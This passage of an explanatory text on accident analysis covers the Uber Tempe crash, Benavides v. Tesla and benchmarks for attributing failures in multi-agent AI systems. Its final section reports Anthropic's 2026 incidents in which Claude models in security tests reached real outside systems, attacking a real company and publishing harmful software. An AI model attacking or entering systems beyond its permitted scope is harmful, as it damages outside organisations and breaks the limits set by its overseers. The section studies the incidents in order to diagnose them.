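The design also included the premise that pedestrians cross near crosswalks. The software didn't give them the goal of crossing the road anywhere else. It could still predict that someone would cross elsewhere, but only if it tracked them continuously as a pedestrian. Herzberg was 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk, and the software never labelled her a pedestrian.

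It is unclear how much this premise contributed by itself. In one passage, the Board blames it for both the wrong labels and the wrong predictions, but elsewhere it treats the labelling as a separate problem. If the labelling was separate, a rule that pedestrians may cross anywhere would have changed nothing, because the software would not have applied it to an object labelled "vehicle" or "bicycle". Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, which identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. But Uber had changed both the crossing rule and the treatment of earlier positions, so the simulation can't show which change was necessary.

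The operators knew that the premise about crosswalks was false, so it was not a shared assumption. Uber trained them to watch for people crossing mid-block, and they told investigators that they routinely encountered such people. Uber's cars had also driven this route about 50,000 times. But the engineers and Vasquez each relied on the other side. The engineers counted on the operator to be attentive in an emergency, and Vasquez acted as if the software could manage without an attentive operator.

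### Why the car did not brake

The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the operator. Uber said the delay was meant to stop false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres. After that second, the software braked hard only if it could still prevent the collision within its limits. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, so it never braked hard just to make an impact less severe.

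The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much this design mattered. When the software registered the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the point of impact.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed on reaching Herzberg |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Immediate, within the software's limits | 31–35 mph |
| Immediate, with the faster build-up Uber allowed after the crash (20 m/s³) | 22–23 mph |
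| Immediate, at the 0.92 g that police found the car could achieve there | Stops after about 21 metres |

The last row is too optimistic, because real brakes take a moment to reach full force. Still, the estimates suggest that removing the one-second delay would have achieved little unless Uber had also relaxed the limits on braking.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber had it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with that system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, and the real car was travelling at about the top of the system's stated range for pedestrians (43 mph). However, when a British research centre repeated the scenario with a dummy, the car also either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

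Volvo and Uber said the two systems were incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. After the crash, Uber worked with Volvo and solved both problems.

### The operator's attention

Vasquez spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards the place where she had put her phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and earlier in the trip she looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the drive. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its log showed no interaction. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues report in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* that she disputed the police claim that she had been streaming the show.

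The Board estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking, which is probably about a second too low. The Board appears to have taken the time left before impact and subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needs to stop. But a car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would have covered at full speed in the same time, so full braking could have started as late as about 1.1 seconds before impact and still stopped the car in time. The correction strengthens the Board's conclusion that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

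### Probable cause and contributing factors

The Board determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road and supervise the software, because her phone had drawn her eyes away throughout the trip.

It listed three contributing factors at Uber's self-driving division and called all of them consequences of an "inadequate safety culture":

- inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
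- ineffective oversight of vehicle operators
- a lack of adequate mechanisms to address operators' "automation complacency", meaning poor monitoring of a system that rarely fails

Two further factors contributed:

- Herzberg, whom the Board described as impaired, crossed the road outside a crosswalk.
- Arizona's Department of Transportation did not sufficiently oversee the testing of automated vehicles.

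The statement doesn't mention the software's predictions, the suppressed braking or the disabled Volvo system. The Board covered these in its separate findings, as risks that Uber failed to manage. It reasoned that people should expect a prototype to fail, so the important question was what safeguards Uber had provided for those failures.

The Board has sometimes included design in the probable cause of a crash. In its 2019 report on a Tesla that hit a parked fire engine in Culver City, California, it attributed the crash to both the driver's inattention and the design of Tesla's Autopilot, which had let the driver disengage. The Tempe evidence could have supported a similar statement. Either an attentive operator or better software would probably have prevented the collision, and the Board had no measurement to justify calling the operator's inattention a "probable cause" and the software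 a contributing factor.

### Asking "why" repeatedly

The simplest root-cause method is to ask why something happened, then ask why again about each answer, often five times. The table starts from three reasonable questions about the crash.

| Step | Why did Vasquez not brake? | Why did the car not brake? | Why was Herzberg crossing there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She was looking down | The software recognised the emergency too late | She may have followed what looked like a path across the median |
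| 2 | She was probably watching her phone | It had predicted her path wrongly | The city had laid decorative bricks in that shape |
| 3 | Supervisors rarely checked the camera footage | It had discarded her earlier positions | The bricks led to a place with no crosswalk |
| 4 | Uber had no safety division | Uber had not adequately assessed the risk of that design | – |

The result of the analysis depends as much on where the analyst stops as on which question the analyst asks. An analyst who stops at the first person who broke a rule will stop at Vasquez when asking about her actions, because Uber prohibited phone use, and at Herzberg when asking about hers, because Arizona law prohibited her from crossing there. When asking about the car, the analyst will find no such person, because the software worked as designed and no law required Uber to keep Volvo's automatic braking on. The analyst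 will therefore tend to find fault with people on the road and not with engineers.

If the analyst keeps asking "why" until they reach a cause that an organisation could change, the questions about Vasquez and the car both lead to Uber's management of safety. This agreement is weaker evidence that management was the root cause than it seems, because managers are responsible for nearly everything in a company and almost any chain of "why" questions about its work will reach them.

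Each step also has more than one true answer. The methamphetamine level in Herzberg's blood strongly indicated impairment, so an analyst could answer the question about her with drug use, without considering the bricks. The Board did so in its analysis, although it could not determine how she had reached the median. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on.

Wrong information can also lead to the wrong repair. Writing before the final report, Stanton and colleagues said that Uber had disabled Volvo's braking because false alarms made the ride erratic. An analyst who believed this might have recommended putting safety before comfort. According to the final report, the reason was interference between the radars, and the repair for that is to change the frequency.

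An essay published by O'Reilly recommends asking "how" rather than "why", because repeated "why" questions restrict the analyst to one causal chain. Dekker (2017), in *The Field Guide*, goes further and argues that accidents have no root or primary cause. On this view, an accident results from several factors that are each necessary but sufficient only together.

### A fault tree

A *fault tree* can represent several necessary factors at once. The analyst puts the accident at the top and works down to the events that could produce it. An AND gate means all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means one is enough. The analyst can then list the *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of events that produce the accident.

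For Tempe, a simple tree has one AND gate:

$$\text{collision} = P \wedge W \wedge B \wedge V \wedge O$$

- *P*: Herzberg is in the car's path.
- *W*: The software predicts her path wrongly until it is nearly too late.
- *B*: The rules on emergency braking prevent the software from stopping the car.
- *V*: Volvo's emergency braking is off.
- *O*: The operator does not brake in time.

All five events belong to the only minimal cut set, so preventing any one of them would probably have prevented the collision. Each therefore passes the counterfactual test and has a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. The fault tree gives no reason to call any one of them the root cause.

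Someone might count the events instead and give Uber a share of responsibility in proportion. But the count depends on how far the analyst divides them:

| How far the analyst divides the events | Total events | Uber's design or staffing |
|---|---|---|
| Herzberg is in the path, the car fails to brake, the operator fails to brake | 3 | 1 |
| The car's failure becomes *W*, *B* and *V* | 5 | 3 |
| The operator's failure becomes looking away, having no second operator and having no alarm for inattention | 7 | 5 |

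Uber's share rises from 33% to 71%, although nothing about the crash has changed. The last row also depends on the plausible but untested assumption that a second operator or an alarm would have prevented the crash.

Changing the event at the top of the tree has a larger effect. If the analyst starts from "nobody is watching the road", the tree contains only the last three events: Vasquez looks away, there is no second operator, and no alarm sounds. It leaves out Herzberg and the software's predictions. Starting from this event may be more useful for preventing the next crash, because the car would have been just as poorly supervised on a night when nobody crossed the road.

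Engineers also use fault trees to calculate how likely an accident is. If the events are independent, they multiply the probabilities below an AND gate. Multiplying them here would be a mistake because the software's good record may have contributed to several of the events. The Board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, argued in a separate statement that success had made both the operator and the company complacent. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and according to Landsberg, Uber removed the second operator partly because testing was going so well. If he was right, the two human safeguards weakened for the same reason, as in a common-cause failure.

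### Leveson's CAST

Nancy Leveson developed the accident analysis method CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory). Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) treats accidents as failures of control. A *controller* is a person, program or organisation that acts on a process and gets feedback about it. A controller with wrong information about the process can act dangerously even when no part has broken.

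The analyst first draws the *control structure*, which shows who or what controls each part of the system, and then asks what each controller was supposed to prevent, what it did, and why that seemed right at the time. The table answers these questions for the Tempe crash. The reasons given for the human decisions are partly inferred, especially for Vasquez, who denied looking at her phone.

| Controller | Action | Basis for it at the time | Missing feedback or check |
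|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Kept going at about 44 mph | It predicted that Herzberg would stay out of the car's path | Her earlier positions |
| Vasquez | Looked away from the road | The car had handled the route many times | An alarm before the last 0.2 seconds |
| Supervisors | Rarely reviewed camera footage | No colleague had reported her, and she had won a performance reward | Routine checks |
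| Engineers | Suppressed braking and disabled Volvo's | They wanted to prevent false alarms and radar interference | An assessment of the combined risk |
| Managers | Removed the second operator | A tablet made note-taking easier, and Uber could run more cars | Evidence on how well lone operators paid attention |
| State officials | Required no application to test | The governor's order did not ask for one | Developers' safety plans |

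CAST leads to a different answer from the "why" questions because the analyst doesn't stop at the first broken rule. The engineers had a sensible reason for each of their decisions, but each decision made the car depend more on the operator. The managers then removed one of the two people in the car. No single decision in the table looks as dangerous as the combination, and Uber had nobody whose only job was to assess the combined risk.

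The method also changes what counts as a repair. Dismissing Vasquez would have left the next operator with the same task and no more supervision. Uber instead brought back the second person in the car, kept Volvo's automatic braking on, and installed a camera that chimes when the operator looks away for several seconds.

An action that seemed right at the time may still have been wrong. Uber taught its operators in their first week that they must not use phones. Its managers also had a warning, having caught 18 operators breaking this rule between April 2017 and February 2018. They dismissed nine and retrained the others, but still checked footage mainly after someone reported a problem.

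Starting from all the controllers makes the first question less important, but the analyst still has to decide where the control structure ends. The analysis will miss any premise outside that structure, just as it would miss one outside a list of components. A structure limited to the car covers only the software and Vasquez. Adding Uber brings in the missing second operator, and adding the federal government brings in its decision to make safety reports voluntary. By the time of the Board's report, only 16 developers had submitted a safety report, while 62 had permits to test in California alone.

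Stanton and colleagues compared eight methods on this crash, including fault trees and CAST. They preferred AcciMap, which arranges decisions by level, from the equipment up to governments and international bodies. Their AcciMap has 39 decisions, actions and events, and it led to 21 recommendations, from putting phones in the glovebox to writing new standards for road tests. But seven of the criteria they used to compare the methods came from Jens Rasmussen, who also devised AcciMap, and they say its good score on these may be unsurprising. For most of the methods, they also found little evidence that two analysts would reach the same result or that the result would be correct.

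### The criminal case

American law bars the use of the Board's reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. Prosecutors assessed criminal liability separately. In March 2019, eight months before the Board finished, the county attorney who had reviewed the case found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020, a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

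| Party | The Board's finding | Criminal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Probable cause | Guilty plea to endangerment |
| Uber | Contributing factors | No charge |

These outcomes are compatible. A prosecutor has to prove that a particular defendant committed a defined crime, and inadequate risk assessment is not necessarily a crime, so Uber could be at fault without being guilty of one. But anyone who knew only the criminal outcome would conclude that Vasquez alone was responsible.

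### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person a *moral crumple zone* if they are blamed when an automated system fails, although they had only limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

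The criminal outcome fits the part of Elish's idea about who takes the blame. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green similarly criticises the Board for inexplicably naming the operator as the probable cause and Uber as only a contributor, after correctly recognising that repeating the same uneventful route had destroyed her vigilance. Green also objects to the term "automation complacency" because it places the fault in the operator's mind. The Board itself wrote that people are very poor at watching automation for failures.

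The evidence about control, by contrast, counts against Vasquez. She could take over at any moment by braking or steering, and she had several seconds to do so. The road was lit, and nothing blocked her view of Herzberg. Her case therefore differs from that of an attentive operator who gets an alarm too late to act on it. The evidence against her is also stronger than in the vignette experiments, where participants mainly blamed drivers whom the automation had left less able to avoid a crash.

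It is harder to tell whether the automation explains her distraction. The Board called the distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". But the video shows her putting her phone in the console about 15 minutes before the drive, so boredom on that trip can't explain why she put it there, though her many earlier trips might. Uber had caught 18 other operators using phones, which suggests that the job encouraged it, although nobody knows how many would have done the same in an ordinary car.

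Elish's concept therefore fits the distribution of blame better than it fits Vasquez's situation. Vasquez had enough control to deserve some blame, but she was the only party to face criminal punishment for a collision that Uber could have prevented in several ways.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury can divide fault between a driver and a manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires constant supervision (Insurance Journal, 2026). He dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

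Jurors had to decide whether the car's design was defective, whether Tesla had failed to warn of its dangers, and whether either failing had legally caused the harm. They also had to divide responsibility between Tesla and McGee, and in August 2025 they assigned 33% to Tesla and 67% to McGee.

Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's compensatory damages as $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. These $42.6 million are Tesla's third of a total of about

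$$\frac{42.6}{0.33} \approx 129 \text{ million dollars}.$$

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, and Tesla has to pay all of that.

The percentages compare the parties' fault and don't measure how much each caused. If the jury was right about Tesla, the crash would not have happened without both McGee's inattention and Tesla's failure, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. The same split might not be right for Tempe. McGee was a customer using a product on sale, while Vasquez's job was to watch a prototype that everyone expected to fail. This made her lapse more serious, but it also gave Uber a stronger duty to check that she was watching.

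Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), last updated on 9 July 2026, lists the appeal as pending. That day the Chamber and other business groups filed a brief asking the court to vacate the verdict. They argue that the verdict would expand the law by requiring carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The appeal may therefore depend partly on the standard for calling a driver-assistance system faulty.

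Florida, joined by Alabama and Georgia, also wants the court to reverse the judgment. If the court doesn't, the states want it to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Using Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensatory damages would limit punitive damages to about $128 million and reduce the total from $243 million to about $170 million. Using the full $129 million would set the limit at $387 million and leave the award unchanged.

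## The Who&When benchmark for tracing agents' mistakes

Many AI systems now consist of several models that pass work to one another and record every step. When such a system fails, the mistake that caused the failure can be hard to find, even after reading the whole record. On Who&When, the most widely used test of this task, the leading methods find the step labelled as the mistake in about half of the short records and in a third to two-fifths of the long ones. The task is difficult partly because a record often contains several mistakes, and correcting any one of them would have prevented the failure.

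### Correcting one component at a time

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, ran a counterfactual test on each component of a photo-captioning system. A visual detector lists words for what the picture shows. A language model with no access to the picture turns those words into 500 likely captions, and a reranker picks the one that fits the picture best. For 1,000 photographs, the researchers paid online workers to correct one component's output, fed the correction back into the system and had workers rate the resulting caption.

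| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The designers had wrongly expected a better detector to help more than a better reranker. A correction may not help if a later component can't use it. In one photograph the detector correctly found a horse, but the language model gave the scene such a low probability that none of its captions described it. The reranker can only choose among the captions it receives, and for 19% of the photographs, most workers found no good caption among its top ten.

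A correction can also make the result worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. After workers corrected the list, the language model produced a caption about a person, because a teddy bear in glasses was too unlikely. Correcting the detector's error exposed a weakness in the language model.

The caption for another picture mentioned a blender that wasn't there. The detector had suggested "blender" with a low score, the language model had built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker had chosen that sentence despite the low score. Nushi and colleagues conclude that nobody can separate the three contributions. A better output from any one component might have kept the blender out, so there may be no single answer to which one was responsible. Designers can still measure the effect of each correction to see what to repair next,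 but the measurements hold only while the other components stay the same.

### How Who&When defines a decisive error

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) set a similar problem for teams of *agents*, language models that each have a role and tools such as a web browser. They gave the teams questions that require web searches and several steps of reasoning, and kept 184 records of failures. Of these, 126 come from teams that a program assembled, with a new team for each question, and have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a team that engineers designed by hand, and have up to 130 steps.

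Three experts then labelled each record with the agent responsible, the step where it went wrong and the reason. This took them 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per record. They were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

The label is meant to mark the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Let τ be the record, and let *Z* be 1 for failure and 0 for success. If τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ is the record after someone corrects what agent *i* did at step *t*, the decisive error is

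$$(i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t)} \; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad Z(\tau) = 1 \;\text{ and }\; Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0.$$

The steps before the correction stay the same, but the later steps change, in the paper's words, "to ensure correctness". This is a problem because a harmless mistake can then count as the decisive error. Suppose an agent misspells a search term at step 2 but finds the right page anyway, and another agent misreads that page at step 6. If we correct the spelling and make every later step correct, the task succeeds, so the misspelling counts as decisive. If we instead let the agents carry on from the corrected spelling as they would have done, the misreading still happens, and only step 6 is decisive.

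The experts probably avoided this problem, because they looked for the most serious mistakes. But they chose the labels by reading the records and judging what would have happened, not by re-running the systems with corrections.

### Three ways of searching a record

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model, GPT-4o, could reproduce the experts' labels. They tried three methods: giving it the whole record at once, giving it one step at a time until it reported a mistake, and having it repeatedly choose which half of the record contained the mistake. The table averages each method's results over short and long records, with and without the correct answer to the original question.

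| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 21% | 12% |
| Whole record at once | 54% | 9% |
| One step at a time | 32% | 14% |
| Repeated halving | 41% | 14% |

Of the three methods, reading the whole record at once named the right agent most often but the right step least often. In at least five out of six cases where it named the right agent, it must have named the wrong step, so it had not found the error. On short records, without being given the correct answer, all three methods found the right step less often than the 19% expected from random guessing. On the longest records, their step accuracy fell to nearly zero.

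The methods were more useful for finding patterns. All three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often in Magentic-One's records. An engineer could use that result to decide which agent to improve, even though the individual attributions behind it were often wrong.

### The best results so far

Those scores were a starting point. The table shows how often more recent methods found the right step in Who&When's records.

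| Method | Model | Short records | Long records |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time (2025), without the correct answer | GPT-4o | 15% | 9% |
| Tracing how errors spread | GPT-4o | 50% | 33% |
| Simulating corrections along a dependency graph | DeepSeek-R1 | 53% | 22% |
| Simulating corrections along a dependency graph | GPT-5 | 48% | 24% |
| Prompting a newer model directly | GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% |
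| Prompting a newer model directly | Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% |

The error-tracing method comes from *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), and the dependency-graph method comes from *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Of these two, only the dependency-graph method uses the correct answer. The last two rows come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Their percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short and 28 long records, so Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.6 Terra on long records is a single record.

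Newer models therefore do about as well with a simple prompt as older models do with elaborate methods. Combining newer models with elaborate methods doesn't necessarily improve results further. When Liao and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with three newer open models, accuracy on short records fell from 50% to about 40%, perhaps because they had written their prompts for GPT-4o.

### Checking constraints, tracing errors and re-running steps

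One approach is to give each step something like the specification that model-based diagnosis needs. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) has a model write constraints based on the tools' documentation, any company policy and what has happened so far. Each constraint has a condition for when it applies and a test. For example, if a shopping assistant reports that 11 T-shirt options are available, the test is to recount them in the database's reply. Another model then reads the list of violations, with the evidence for each, and picks the step where the failure became unrecoverable.

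On 39 failed customer-service conversations, adding the violations raised step accuracy from 30% to 43%. But a violation shows only that something went wrong at a step, and may be a consequence of the decisive error. In one record, the agent directing the team wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded and planned accordingly. Much later, a safety filter blocked a request. The automated diagnosis picked the block as the decisive error, although the false assumption had come first.

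Liao and colleagues' method addresses this confusion between errors and their consequences. It traces the wrong final answer back to the earlier steps that supplied its information. It then goes forwards through those steps and marks where a deviation enters, where later agents repeat it and where it is corrected. A separate search looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. The tracing and the loop search together produce at most four candidates, and a model judges which of them, if corrected, would have prevented the failure. Accuracy on short records drops from 50% to 33% without the loop search, and to 13% without the tracing.

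These methods rely on a model's judgment of what would have happened. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead tested suspected steps by re-running the system from each one. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures from three systems and includes the software needed to re-run them. Re-running raised average step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, which means only six more failures were traced to the correct step.

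A re-run is less conclusive than it seems because agents behave differently each time. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, point out that developers may be unable to tell whether a failure came from a real defect, from chance or from the environment. Suppose that a system succeeds in 40% of re-runs from step 6 with nothing changed, and in 90% after the right correction. One success after a correction then favours the hypothesis that the correction works by only

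$$\frac{0.9}{0.4} = 2.25 \text{ to } 1.$$

Five successes in a row would favour it by about 58 to 1. An investigator therefore needs many re-runs with and without the correction. This is the idea behind the resampling Anthropic has used on real incidents.

### Fuller records

Who&When's records contain what each agent wrote but not everything it received, such as its instructions and the messages it could see. If an agent leaves out a key fact, an investigator can't tell whether the agent overlooked it or never received it. Chen and colleagues estimate that these missing inputs make reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the records.

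TraceElephant includes the missing inputs and each system's design. When the researchers hid this information, their best method without re-runs found the right step in 17% of records, down from 30%, and the right agent in 54%, down from 66%. Fuller records therefore helped far more than re-running did.

Early mistakes remained hard to find even with full records. In Magentic-One's runs, the method found 52% of the decisive errors in the last third of a record but only 8% of those in the first third. An early planning mistake may look reasonable until a later search fails.

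### Information in a model's internal states

A model may contain information about the faulty step that its answer doesn't reflect. To test this, Zheng and colleagues trained *probes*, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. For each step in a record, the probe predicted whether the experts had labelled it as the mistake. The researchers used seven small open models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters.

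For all seven models, the probes found the mistaken step more often than any prompting method did. With the largest, Qwen 7B, the probe was right on 48% of short records, against 14% for the best prompt. The researchers then strengthened the link between the parts of the models that attend to the mistaken step and the parts that produce the answer. This raised Qwen 7B's own accuracy to 30%.

The researchers conclude that the models encode more about failures than their answers show. The results support this, but the comparison favours the probes, which were trained on labelled records, while the prompted models were given none. A probe could do well partly by learning the experts' habits, such as which kinds of step they usually labelled. The intervention has the same advantage, because the researchers used labelled records to choose which parts of the model to connect. If habits explain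 much of the gap, a probe trained on Who&When should do much worse on records that other experts labelled using a different rule.

### One failure, four possible labels

Suppose that a user asks an assistant to move a meeting, and four steps follow one another:

1. The user writes "Move my meeting with Sam to Friday", but has meetings with both Sam Lee and Sam Ortiz.
2. A planning agent guesses Sam Lee without asking. The user meant Sam Ortiz.
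3. A checking agent, whose job is to catch unclear requests, approves the plan.
4. A calendar agent moves the meeting with Sam Lee, as instructed.

A clearer request, a question from the planner or a proper check would each have prevented the error. Each of the first three steps is therefore a cause, with a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. The only minimal diagnosis contains all three, because the error required all of them to go wrong. If a benchmark allows only one label per record, the label depends on the rule used to choose among these steps.

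| Rule | Label |
|---|---|
| Earliest sufficient correction by anyone | Step 1, the user |
| Earliest sufficient correction by an agent | Step 2, the planner |
| The point where the last responsible checker misses the error | Step 3, the checker |
| The correction that changes the outcome when later steps stay as recorded | Step 4, the calendar agent |

Who&When uses the second rule, since it labels only agents, while TraceElephant uses the third. Chen and colleagues reason that a mistake is still recoverable while a checker has the job of catching it, so they assign the failure to the checker if it misses the mistake. Their rule therefore depends on each agent's duties as well as on what caused the failure. The planner that made the original mistake isn't blamed, so adding a careless checker to a system would improve the planner's record.

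The fourth rule follows from how Wang and colleagues simulate corrections. Their method corrects a record from the beginning up to a given step, leaves the later steps unchanged, and has a model predict the outcome. It credits each step with the improvement gained by correcting that step as well as the earlier ones. Applied literally, correcting the user's request doesn't change the outcome here, because the planner still chooses Sam Lee in the record. The outcome changes only when the correction reaches step 4, so that step gets the credit even though the calendar agent did exactly what it was told.

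The same issue affects one of their real examples. A team of agents had to find a missing character in a short computer program. A web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the agent directing the team passed them on at step 9, and an assistant made up an answer from them at step 12. Wang and colleagues report that correcting step 8 or step 9 was not enough, and they label step 12 as the mistake because correcting it reduced the failure most. But if the assistant had received complete definitions and been free to respond to them, it might not have made anything up.

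Researchers have also disagreed about particular labels. In one of Who&When's records, Barke and colleagues found that the team of agents had recovered from the labelled mistake by switching to another agent. The researchers moved the label to a later step, where an agent invented a file path.

Before discussing their labels, TraceElephant's annotators had an agreement score of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If the researchers counted any difference in step as a disagreement, 0.64 means two experts chose the same step about two-thirds of the time. The best automated method matched the final labels half as often as the experts matched each other, so unclear labels can't explain all of its errors. But nobody should expect a method to score near 100%, and a method that follows one labeling rule perfectly will score poorly on a benchmark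 that uses another.

The choice of label may matter little to someone who wants to prevent the next error. The company could make users pick a contact from a list, have the planner ask whenever two contacts match, or improve the checker. The best repair depends on what each would cost and how many other errors it would prevent, and neither can be determined from the earliest step.

### When a user is part of the record

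Who&When treats the user's question as given, so it can't attribute a failure to the user. In Tau-bench, a 2024 benchmark, one model acts as a shop's customer-service agent and another plays the customer. The benchmark's software includes a tool that has a model assign each failure to the user, the agent or the environment (the shop's tools and data). This separates a customer giving the wrong order number from an agent mistyping the right one. But the tool assigns each failure to only one source, even when both the customer and the agent contributed, such as when the customer leaves out a detail and the agent guesses it.

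Barke and colleagues' results suggest that such cases are common. They attributed 13 of the 39 failed tau-bench conversations they examined to "under-specified" intent, meaning that the agent lacked information it needed at that point. The label doesn't specify whether the customer should have supplied the information or the agent should have asked for it. Their automated method never assigned this category correctly in three runs, with or without the constraint violations. One likely reason is that the constraints check the agent's actions against rules and data, and a request with a missing detail may not violate any of them.

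Tau2-bench, the 2025 successor, gives the customer tools as well. In its telephone-support tasks, the agent can change the customer's account, but only the customer can change the phone's settings. Researchers can also run the tasks with the agent controlling everything. If the agent succeeds alone but fails when it has to guide a customer, it probably knew the solution, and the problem was in the communication or the customer's actions. To tell which, an investigator has to check the record to see whether the customer followed the instructions.

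*REALCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for agents that work through a computer's command line. Each of its 101 tasks comes in two versions with the same goal and final test. In one, the agent receives complete instructions at the start. In the other, a scripted user reveals the requirements gradually, corrects the agent, changes its constraints and decides whether to permit risky actions.

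With 11 models running in the program Claude Code, the average success rate was almost the same with complete instructions (47.4%) as with the user (46.8%). However, 17.9% of runs changed from failure to success when the user took part, and 18.5% from success to failure. The user may not have caused all of these changes, because an agent can succeed once and fail the next time on identical instructions. If success were random, with the same probability on every task, about 25% of runs would change in each direction.

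RealCLI also checks how the agent worked with the user. In one example, a scripted user asks the agent to bundle some files, including sensitive ones, and presents this as an everyday habit; the agent should recognise the possible leak. Of the interactive runs that passed the final test, 91% failed at least one such check, so the final test often missed faults in the collaboration. Agents followed a series of changed requirements in 98.8% of the relevant cases, but kept to earlier constraints in only 54.4% and handled conflicting instructions properly in 29.3%.

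A person who sees the agent comply with each new message could easily assume it is still following the old ones. Liu and colleagues count the resulting error as the agent's failure, because they check only the agent's behaviour. The scripted user may contradict an earlier instruction or withhold a requirement, but the benchmark never counts this as a fault. That makes sense for testing agents, which have to cope with unclear users. In a real dispute between a user and an agent, an investigator would also have to re-run the task with a clearer user message and decide how much the user could reasonably have expected the agent to work out or ask about.

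## Anthropic's revised diagnosis of its 2026 security-test incidents

During security tests in 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models gained access to the real computer systems of outside organisations. They had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests had noticed. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to this operational failure. By September, after re-running the models on edited versions of the records, it had concluded that the models were also at fault.

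In these tests, a model has to find information hidden on another machine in a fictional scenario. To learn what the model can do, Anthropic switches off the safeguards that normally block such activity. This is safe only if the machines are offline. Anthropic assumed they were offline when it ran the tests, and the models shared that assumption when they judged what they had reached.

### The July diagnosis

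Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what the company found when it reviewed 141,006 test runs.

| Model | What happened | How the model described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | It attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Mythos 5 | It published harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed | Simulated |
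| Internal research model | It entered an unrelated organisation's systems, then stopped | Simulated, until it recognised a real company |

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. The harness is the software that runs a test. The models had been misinformed, and because such exercises often include realistic details, a realistic target did not prove that anything was wrong. The newest of the three models had stopped by itself. Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign but warned that three isolated incidents were not enough to show that newer models behaved better.

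A cautious first diagnosis was reasonable. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* argues that a bad action doesn't by itself establish misalignment, and notes that researchers who investigated worrying behaviour more closely have mostly found benign explanations. In this case, closer investigation led to a less benign explanation than the first diagnosis.

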